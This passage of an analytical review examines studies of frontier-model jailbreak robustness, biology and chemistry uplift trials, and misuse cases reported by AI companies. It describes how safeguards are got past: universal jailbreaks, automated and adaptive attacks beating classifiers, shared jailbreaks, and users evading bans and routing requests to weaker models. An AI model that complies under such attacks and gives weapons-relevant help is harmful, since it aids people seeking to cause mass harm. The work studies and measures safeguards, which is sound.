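An attack that passed the third round in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. This standard is in one respect easier than that of Anthropic's latest bounty, which required success on every question across several kinds of weapon.

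The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks and the estimated cost of finding one by random search.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost to find one in any domain | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
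| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. The red-teamer's experience also made a great difference against the weaker pair. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the hand-built attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to a particular model, and tailored attacks would probably have done even better.

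Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking even though they ran at a medium reasoning setting in the first round, while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest setting throughout. Timm and colleagues say that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.

Biology was the exception for the weaker pair, since random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. SpaceXAI seems to have improved its biology safeguards recently. The hand-built attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, though Grok 4.5 was about as exposed as Grok 4.3, or more so, in the other four domains. These results fit AISI's finding that companies defend biology best.

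Timm and colleagues credit the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences, starting with the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI activated in 2025 under their threshold policies. A comparison of four companies cannot prove that the policies caused the difference, because a company that worries more about misuse may both write a stricter policy and build better safeguards. Still, the difference is what one would expect if the policies had worked at this stage.

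### How the scorer's errors affect the count

Timm and colleagues had a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, score the answers because there were too many to read by hand. An answer counted as a success if it helped with the harmful request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. The researchers did not check whether those details were correct.

Five FAR.AI red-teamers labelled 600 answers themselves to check the scorer's reliability. The scorer wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. It therefore made safeguards look stronger than they were, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks.

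The effect on the 75% cut-off is larger than it may sound. If the errors fell evenly, an attack that truly worked on a share *t* of requests would get a measured success rate of

0.764*t* + 0.023(1 − *t*).

*t* would have to be about 98% for this to reach 75%. An attack that worked on 90% of requests would usually miss the cut-off.

In biology, the scorer missed a third of real successes. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every biological request would average only 67% and would probably not count as a pass. The errors can't be spread quite that evenly, because ten biology attacks did pass on Grok 4.3. The human check also covered only 60 successful biology answers, so the true miss rate could be much lower or higher. Still, the clean result in biology is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, especially for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose safeguards failed in every other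 area tested.

The scorer probably did not miss many successful jailbreaks of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. For this check, the red-teamers read 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after reviewing disputed cases, judged that none was a successful jailbreak. But because they found no successes, they could not estimate how often the scorer would miss one on those models.

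### When a search finds nothing

FAR.AI's cost estimate is roughly a product of three numbers:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack.

The imagined attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Each remaining attack is tested further, for a total of 103 attempts, to confirm that it is universal. The researchers also adjust for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are less of a weakness than ten different ideas. On Grok 4.5, about one random attack in 16 was universal, so the search takes little time or effort.

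If no attack works, the middle number is unknown and the researchers can only set a lower limit on it. Suppose that a share *p* of all possible attacks is universal. The chance that 1,000 random attacks include none of them is

(1 − *p*)^1,000,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A higher share would probably have produced at least one success, so Timm and colleagues take 0.3% as the most that their result allows. At that rate an attacker would need to try about 330 attacks on average, and they price a search of that length at $14,200.

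The bound is the same for all 12 pairings of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and cyber on Claude Fable 5. It reflects how long FAR.AI searched, so it cannot show which of the 12 has the best protection. If the researchers had tried 10,000 random attacks and still found nothing, the bound for the same models would have been about ten times as high.

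Timm and colleagues overstate their result when they write that they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a jailbreak exists. The figure is a lower bound on the average cost for someone who draws random combinations from the same stock of components, and a lucky or more skilled attacker could spend much less. Many jailbreaks could also exist even though the search found none. If 100,000 of the 100 million combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 37% of the time.

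FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which query the model repeatedly and adjust to its responses, because running them on every model and request would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that performed best. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

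Two competent tests of GPT-5.5 produced very different results. AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for cyber in six hours, but when FAR.AI later tried its 1,500 attacks on the model too, it found none in any domain. OpenAI's updates may have closed the hole in the meantime. AISI may also have succeeded because its experts could study the model's responses and adjust, as a determined attacker would. Six hours of expert time costs less than $14,200 at any rate below about $2,300 an hour.

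OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol support a similar point. OpenAI reports that Sol refused 59% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. A model can let through many individual attacks and still have no jailbreak that reaches 75% across a domain. OpenAI presents these figures as evidence of better training in the model itself, so its separate classifiers might have caught some of the requests that Sol did not refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of the company's confidence in the newer model to internal and external jailbreak testing.

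FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum standard, so a model that passes may still be open to attacks that nobody tried, however many it withstood. A model that fails has holes that its developer could have closed with publicly described methods. I would put more weight on the failures, because one working universal jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard can be beaten.

### Cisco's 88%

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported a much more alarming number, attack success rates of up to 88%, alongside an account of how researchers at Cisco, the networking company, got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers got information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*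 also describes. A reader could easily conclude that 88% of attempts to get bioweapons information had succeeded.

The Next Web's range of 8% to 88% across 15 models matches a general safety study that Cisco had published in May, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). Conley and Chang tested many kinds of harmful request, including hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and do not discuss a separate rate for biological weapons. The five-turn result may well be right, and it would be worrying if the answers were useful. But The Next Web gives no success rate for that test, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers succeeded in most conversations or only a few.

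Conley and Chang tested whether models that refuse a single harmful prompt also resist an attacker who continues the conversation. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and then ran 6,986 attacks, across all 15 models, in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. A company that tested only single prompts would have badly misjudged some of these models. Single prompts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 2.19% of the time, and the longer attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time. The rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

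The 88% rate was for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the rate fell to 43.47%. Longer conversations did not always help the attacker. Against Amazon's three Nova models, the longer attacks succeeded less often than single prompts. One of these models, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest rate in the range, 7.89%.

These percentages can't be compared with FAR.AI's results, because an attack success rate and a count of universal jailbreaks measure different things. Two models could both have a 25% attack success rate. On the first, one jailbreak in four works on every request and the others never work. On the second, every jailbreak works on a quarter of requests. Only the first has a universal jailbreak, so someone who needs help with a long weapons project would much prefer that model.

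The studies also have no model in common, and Cisco's models were mostly older. Conley and Chang say their results do not describe finished products with content filters, such as misuse classifiers. They chose prompts partly because models found them hard to resist, so the rates don't estimate how often misuse succeeds in ordinary use. But Cisco's test was more realistic in one respect, because its attackers, unlike FAR.AI's, could adapt during a conversation.

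The two studies agree on which companies' models were weakest. Cisco's longer attacks succeeded most often against Grok and Gemini models. They succeeded about 11% to 16% of the time against Anthropic's models and about 12% to 25% against OpenAI's. The two groups used different models, attacks and scoring rules, so their similar rankings are unlikely to come from a quirk of either test.

### What hours and dollars measure

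AISI reported how many hours a particular expert, with particular tools and prior knowledge, took to find an attack. FAR.AI reported the dollar cost of the model queries in an automated search, which excludes the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that, for attackers without the toolkit, the dollar figures can be used to compare models but not as an absolute cost.

The dollar figures also leave out any accounts an attacker would lose. FAR.AI's first round alone sent each model 60,000 requests for dangerous help, which account-level monitoring should detect. So in practice, a beginner with no toolkit could not break Grok 4.5 for $58. A skilled attacker might spend less than that on queries, since more than three-quarters of the hand-built attacks worked.

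Both measures count the effort of finding a jailbreak, but using one that somebody else has found may take almost none. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and posts it online, thousands of people who could never have found it themselves could use it. This is one reason the average attacker's skill is a poor guide to how strong a safeguard needs to be.

The difficulty of finding a jailbreak also matters more when the jailbreak stops working sooner. Suppose an attacker needs help every day for 30 days and can find a new jailbreak in seven hours. If the company never notices, the attacker spends only those seven hours. If the company fixes each vulnerability within a day, and the next is just as hard to find, the attacker must spend 210 hours and sustain expert-level work for a month. If each fix takes a week, the attacker needs only five jailbreaks, or 35 hours. Faster patching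 can therefore make the same safeguard take several times as long to defeat, but neither AISI's figures in hours nor FAR.AI's figures in dollars account for patching.

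## Whether refused help lowers an attacker's chance of success

A safeguard can remove only the help the model would have given. If an attacker has the same 6% chance of finishing a dangerous project with a search engine as with a model without safeguards, even an unbreakable safeguard would not lower that chance.

More generally, let p₀ be the chance of success without the model, p₁ the chance with an unguarded model, and *b* the share of attackers who get past the safeguard. The safeguard then lowers the average chance of success by

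(1 − *b*) × (p₁ − p₀).

Red-teaming gives evidence on *b*, but *b* doesn't matter if the second factor, the uplift, is zero. The formula also makes two assumptions that can be false: that attackers who get past the safeguard would gain as much from the model as those who don't, and that a jailbreak leaves the model's answers as good as before.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test each model with and without its safeguards. A model that readily answers dangerous requests may be safe to release if it has no dangerous ability, while one that refuses every such request may still be far too dangerous to release with open weights. They reviewed companies' published reports in early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested both versions.

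### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on uplift in a physical laboratory, conducted in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus employed in gene therapy.

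The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group received protocols or technical instruction, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

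The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is about as consistent with models cutting success by three-quarters as with models more than doubling it.

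Partial results tended to favour the model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis designed after they saw how few people had finished. They estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

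The same analysis put the gain for the core sequence at only 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A weapons project has many tasks, and compounding the 1.42 figure over just three of them would have given a gain of nearly 2.9 times. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, a ratio of 1.32 raises that to about 8.7%, so a perfect safeguard would prevent about two successes per hundred novices. It would prevent about nine at the top of the interval and add about two at the bottom, where the model hinders novices.

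The models' mistakes partly explain the weak result. In the DNA assembly task, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, which novices would have struggled to notice. The way participants used the models also contributed, as 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

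Hong and colleagues state that the models ran without safety classifiers. Switching off a classifier does not remove a model's training to refuse, but that training is unlikely to have caused many refusals because the task involved a harmless gene-therapy virus. The trial therefore compared something close to p₁ with p₀. Its null result is not evidence that safeguards work, because the main ones were off. It does suggest that if the companies' classifiers had blocked every request, novices like these might not have lost much useful help.

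The result from Hong and colleagues applies to the models of mid-2025. Participants did not get GPT-5 until 7 August or Claude Opus 4.1 until 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Later models may make fewer errors in sequences, and users may learn to ask better questions, though neither change would give a beginner hands-on skill.

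### Work on a screen and on paper

Novices gain much more from models when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people worked on hard biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure is 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

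The group with models scored no higher than the control group on one of the eight task sets, a long virology design problem (0.534 versus 0.582). The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for that problem and suspect that this removed most of what a model could add, although they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

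Planning an attack on paper falls between the two. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon assigned 527 people with limited technical training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a pre-release model. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. A gain counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

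Only the radiological plans met that standard. In the chemical domain, specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the cases they assessed, but the chemical plans showed no material uplift. A model can evidently give expert-level answers without much improving the user's plan, which is a problem for any test based only on the answers.

### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

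In June 2026 Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about attackers with far more money and training, writing in its *System Card* (2026) that it thinks "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, but it has some of Fable 5's extra safeguards lifted and is open only to vetted partners. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare experts a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

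Anthropic's strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

If all six teams were equally good, the teams without specialists would take the top two places one time in five. The result therefore fits Anthropic's reading that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. The time saved is also the graders' estimate.

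The tests that dealt directly with weapons were small and gave mixed results, and nobody tested the resulting designs in a laboratory. Anthropic compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. In a biological exercise, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model was weak at original ideas, was too optimistic and tended to carry out plans even after pointing out their flaws.

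Anthropic's judgement is compatible with the wet-lab trial. Hong and colleagues measured whether beginners could complete physical tasks using 2025 models, while Anthropic assessed how a much stronger model affected trained people's plans. The trial is better evidence for its narrower claim because it randomly assigned participants and measured an objective outcome. Anthropic's judgement covers current models and the people who could do the most damage, but it is based on small exercises and opinion.

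Novices may now gain more from a model's help, too. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though it said it was hard to be sure. In September, it judged that the successor, Mythos 5.1, had this ability.

If uplift grows with the user's expertise, as Anthropic's testers found in chemistry, a safeguard built to stop novices targets the people the model helps least. Anthropic has responded by adding classifiers to Fable 5 that detect advanced biology research and, in its apps, pass the request to a weaker model. The classifiers could deny trained attackers much of the uplift, but many honest researchers who want the same help will have to apply for special access.

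### What attack success rates count

An attack success rate counts the answers that a scorer accepts as harmful, which is one step before measuring uplift. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) checked how far such a score can be trusted. They ran 225 automated attacks on each of two older models, asking for explosives instructions, a phishing email and help breaking into a computer, and had a language model score the answers.

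| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the automated judge called successful | 40.0% | 60.9% |
| Attacks that gave actionable harmful content, on a human reading | 0% | 45.8% |

One of the researchers read every answer the automated judge had passed and counted only those with concrete steps someone could carry out. Riegler and colleagues call the result the "Effective Harm Rate". The judge had often passed Claude's refusals because they followed the layout the prompt asked for. The 40% is therefore a very poor measure of how much dangerous help Claude gave, and the judge's errors differed so much between the two models that its scores can't be used to compare them.

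The zero is also somewhat uncertain because one person read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Two automated graders using a published rubric rated 4.9% and 11.6% of the attacks on Claude as harmful, against about 43% for GPT-4o. Those figures don't show that the zero is wrong, because the rubric is looser than the human standard and also gives credit for partial compliance. Automated scorers can also miss real successes, as FAR.AI's did nearly a quarter of the time.

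The Effective Harm Rate measures how often a model gives usable answers, not how much harm they cause. Nobody followed the instructions to see whether they worked, and a criminal who gets a usable phishing email from GPT-4o might have written one just as good without it. The rate improves on the raw score, but the Amazon trial shows that even expert-level answers may add little.

Even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker a worse answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reports that one method cut a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by as much as 91%, while others did not reduce it. In those tests, larger Llama 3.1 models from Meta did not keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones. Developers could reasonably hope that an attacker who got past their classifiers would often get a much weaker assistant.

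The hope that jailbreaking would make models much less capable has faded. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of science questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, reasoning at its highest setting, lost 7.7%. An automated attack lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and on 25 harmful biology prompts it got past Anthropic's deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

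The questions were multiple-choice. The researchers credited each jailbreak with its best result from ten ways of prompting, so a less skilled attacker would probably lose more accuracy. Accuracy fell more on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test of a multi-step task, the average loss was 40%. Laboratory troubleshooting may be more like that task than like answering multiple-choice questions. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe, which seems right for the strongest models.

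### Whether ten hours of delay matters

Some critics argue that a capable person can jailbreak almost any model in about ten hours, a trivial delay in a months-long weapons project. Defenders reply that novices lack the skill, that bans interrupt the work and that newer classifiers are much harder to beat.

The critics' arithmetic is correct. Participants in the wet-lab trial each had 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, and 94% of them did not finish the core sequence. Ten hours is about 6% of those 156 hours and half a percent of a working year. A safeguard that only delayed each project by ten hours would hardly justify the burden on honest users.

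However, the ten hours were an expert's work. The best evidence that novices can also get round safeguards comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty in doing so. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly hindered misuse was fair for the models they tested, but only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model with Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers. In Anthropic's own tests, those classifiers blocked most of the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the eight task sets in the study. Some participants also had experience of testing models or writing prompts. The 89.6% mostly reflects how little refusal training did in 2025, and a novice would probably find it much harder to get round current classifiers.

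A novice who can't find a jailbreak may still be able to copy one. An experienced biologist may know nothing about jailbreaking language models, and could lose the most from a refusal. A well-funded group can hire someone who does know, much as Anthropic paired its biologists with experts in using models. The ten-hour objection therefore applies more strongly to organised groups than to people who work alone.

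Whether bans help depends on how much a ban disrupts the attacker's work. Suppose that a company has a 5% chance each day of catching an attacker who is misusing its model. The attacker's chance of going 30 days uncaught is then 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Even several bans are only a nuisance if the attacker can open a new account in an hour, but the first ban may end the project if it leads to a police investigation. How often companies catch real attackers has to be estimated from the record of observed misuse, but a count of closed accounts alone can't establish whether bans lower an attacker's chance of success.

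Classifiers have improved, within limits. Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried, including attacks developed by experienced red-teamers, almost never got past Anthropic's current classifier. The automated attack got past it nearly every time. Classifiers are now a real obstacle to attackers who rely on known tricks, but they may do little more than delay those who can run an automated search.

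A safeguard reduces harm by making some attackers give up, getting others caught, and keeping others from ever finding a way in. Attackers who get through keep nearly all of the uplift, so both sides of the dispute go wrong when they treat a safeguard as a delay imposed on every attacker. The benefit depends on how much the model would have helped the people it stops. If they are mostly novices and novices gain little, the benefit is small however long a jailbreak takes.

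### The missing experiment

Researchers would measure that benefit directly by giving the same tasks to three randomly assigned groups: one without a model, one with the guarded model and one with the same model unguarded. The difference in success rates between the last two groups is the uplift the safeguard removes. Dividing it by the difference between the unguarded group and the group without a model gives the share of uplift removed.

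Existing studies cover different parts of this design.

| Study | No model | Model with safeguards | Model with fewer or no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Internet only | Not tested | Classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Internet only | Mid-2025 models | Not tested |
| Gupta and colleagues | Internet only | Later retest with new protections | Pre-release model |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 chemistry trial | Internet only (three people) | Not tested | Helpful-only model |

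Amazon's retest comes closest to testing whether refused help lowers an attacker's chance of success. After finding radiological uplift, the company trained the model further against the relevant attacks and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the new version no longer exceeded their thresholds. That is encouraging, but a fall in uplift from 11% to 9% of the scale would have been enough to pass, so the result doesn't show that the uplift had gone. Gupta and colleagues also list a 2024 trial of Claude 3 that included both a standard and a helpful-only version, but that model came before Anthropic's classifiers.

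To measure how much a model helps, a trial needs a comparison group that works without one. The developer of a model called Beam ran a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant. Comparing two models can't support that conclusion, because both might help a great deal and to the same degree.

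The number of participants needed is a serious obstacle. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model and 8.7% with one, researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the effect of a safeguard that removes half of that difference would take about four times as many. A trial is feasible when the outcome is more common. Detecting a gap like the one in cell culture, 55.3% against 68.8%, would take only about 200 people per group, but succeeding at cell culture is far from producing a weapon.

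Choosing a task for the trial is also difficult. Researchers can't let volunteers make a real weapon, but a classifier that works properly wouldn't block help with a harmless substitute, so the safeguard would appear useless. Researchers could retrain the classifier for the trial to treat the harmless task as forbidden. The trial would then test how well that kind of classifier blocks help, but not whether the company's rules forbid the right things.

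Participants in the guarded group would also need a reason to keep trying to get around the safeguard, because it would look stronger than it is if they gave up at the first refusal. The researchers could pay participants who succeed, allow several weeks, give some participants a known jailbreak, and enforce bans as the company would. Including a group of trained biologists would show whether the safeguard reduces the model's help more for people who benefit more from that help.

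Finally, the researchers would have to record which safeguard stopped each request. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) placed extra filters behind commercial models and measured how much more often the whole system intervened on sensitive biology questions than on matched harmless ones. With Claude Opus, the gap was 55.3 percentage points before the extra filters acted. Of the two filter set-ups that met the study's standard, one lowered the gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. Without a record of which safeguard intervened, Mahato would have attributed Claude's own refusals to the filters. Mahato measured answers to benchmark questions and does not claim to have shown a reduction in biological risk.

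## Misuse observed on AI companies' platforms

Outsiders depend mostly on AI companies to learn what people with real projects do when they encounter a safeguard. The companies can see much of the traffic on their own services and publish selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest account, covering activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is the closest thing to field evidence on safeguards, but Anthropic is judging its own protections and chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

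### From a flag to a ban

Account enforcement means finding the people who break a company's rules and cutting off their access. An investigation often starts with a misuse classifier. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and staff then looked into who had sent it. Other investigations start with a tip, as when All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, alerted Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic.

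Investigators then search for other accounts run by the same people and try to identify the organisation behind them, because banning one account does little to stop an operator who has twenty. They ban the accounts they find, and may warn victims, other AI companies and the authorities. Engineers then use the case to improve detection. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the company responded to one extortion operation by starting work on a classifier for that kind of activity and another new detection method.

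A classifier can withhold an answer, but a ban usually comes after the user has had some help. The extortionist in that case may have hit 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The ban may have protected later victims, but it came too late for these organisations. Retraining could do more good than the ban, because a classifier built from one case can stop other users who try the same thing. Anthropic gives no figures on how often that happens.

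Investigators also need records, but some customers reach Claude through services with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep the content of conversations. Anthropic found covert users using such a service to hide.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform. The people in all five cases were working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim they intended harm.

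In one case, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked every exchange linked to requests for Claude to write a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. Gain-of-function research alters an organism genetically to give it new or stronger properties. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

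The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' locations. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform and had set it up to send sensitive biology requests to a rival company's more permissive model. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. The classifier blocked the original request, but Anthropic reports no sign that the block or the bans delayed the research.

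A second scientist spent weeks planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic puts both models in its weakest class and guards them less strictly. It estimates that the help was mainly clerical. That may slightly understate what the safeguards let through, because Anthropic's own description includes study design and deciding which experiments mattered most.

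In the third case, a customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. In about an hour, the model produced the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses and statistical plan. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. Making a weapon would still take far more than a grant application, and the laboratory already had the facilities and staff that a novice would lack.

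In the last two cases, the classifiers let most of the work through by design, because their narrow rules did not cover new compounds with medical uses. One researcher built an atlas of venom toxins and a system for generating improved versions. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. The company banned the accounts for evading its regional limits, which is much easier to establish than intent. It concluded that only vetted users should get its most advanced biology capabilities.

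None of the five cases involved a novice, the type of attacker for whom Anthropic designed its main biological threshold. The cases don't show whether safeguards deterred novices, very few novices tried, or their attempts were too crude to count as notable.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses.

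Press coverage made the cases sound more clear-cut. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, describes "several potential plots", but also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying of the chikungunya work, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report in advance, told Volz that it contained examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers, which goes further than Anthropic's account. The difference affects any estimate of harm avoided, because if the chikungunya team wanted a vaccine, blocking its grant application prevented no attack and may have slowed useful research.

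### Whether safeguards pushed users to weaker models

Anthropic concludes from the bird flu case that its safeguards are robust enough "to force researchers to use weaker and less safeguarded models". If that is right, the safeguards left the researcher with less help, and the case is evidence of the third grade (a change in what real users do).

The researcher stayed on Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it and then moved to Haiku 4.5. They may have done so because they knew the stronger models would refuse, or because they were used to a cheap model and found it good enough. Anthropic reports no attempt to use a stronger model, and a refusal followed by a switch to a weaker one would be much better evidence that safeguards influenced the choice. The orthopoxvirus case also shows that a covert user could get a great deal of work out of a stronger model when the request fell outside the classifier's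 rules.

A different kind of misuse provides better evidence. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract the cyber abilities of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train its own. Anthropic reports that its cyber safeguards degraded these attempts until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because, by their own account, those models had weaker safeguards, so price and habit can't explain the switch. Fable's safeguards protected Fable more than they protected anyone else, because the employees continued the project with less guarded models, one of them Anthropic's own.

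Anthropic's broadest finding is that none of the misuse in its report involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, though Zhipu's campaign appears to be the one exception. In discussing the cyber cases, Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful tasks. Several other factors could also explain the models' near absence from the reported misuse.

Timing partly explains this. Anthropic's report covers nine months ending in August, and Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 in June 2026. It detected four of the five biology cases in May, so those users could hardly have chosen Fable when they began.

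Mythos is absent from the observed misuse largely because Anthropic gives it only to vetted partners. At least one criminal, a Russian-speaking extortionist, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This suggests that restricted access kept the extortionist out, but it doesn't show how the classifiers would have performed against someone like that who had access.

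Price is a weaker but still plausible explanation. Google's threat researchers consider the cost of premium models one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). A user who sends thousands of routine messages has good reason to pick a cheap model. This explanation doesn't apply to people who steal access, as several of the attackers in Anthropic's report did, because they don't pay for their usage.

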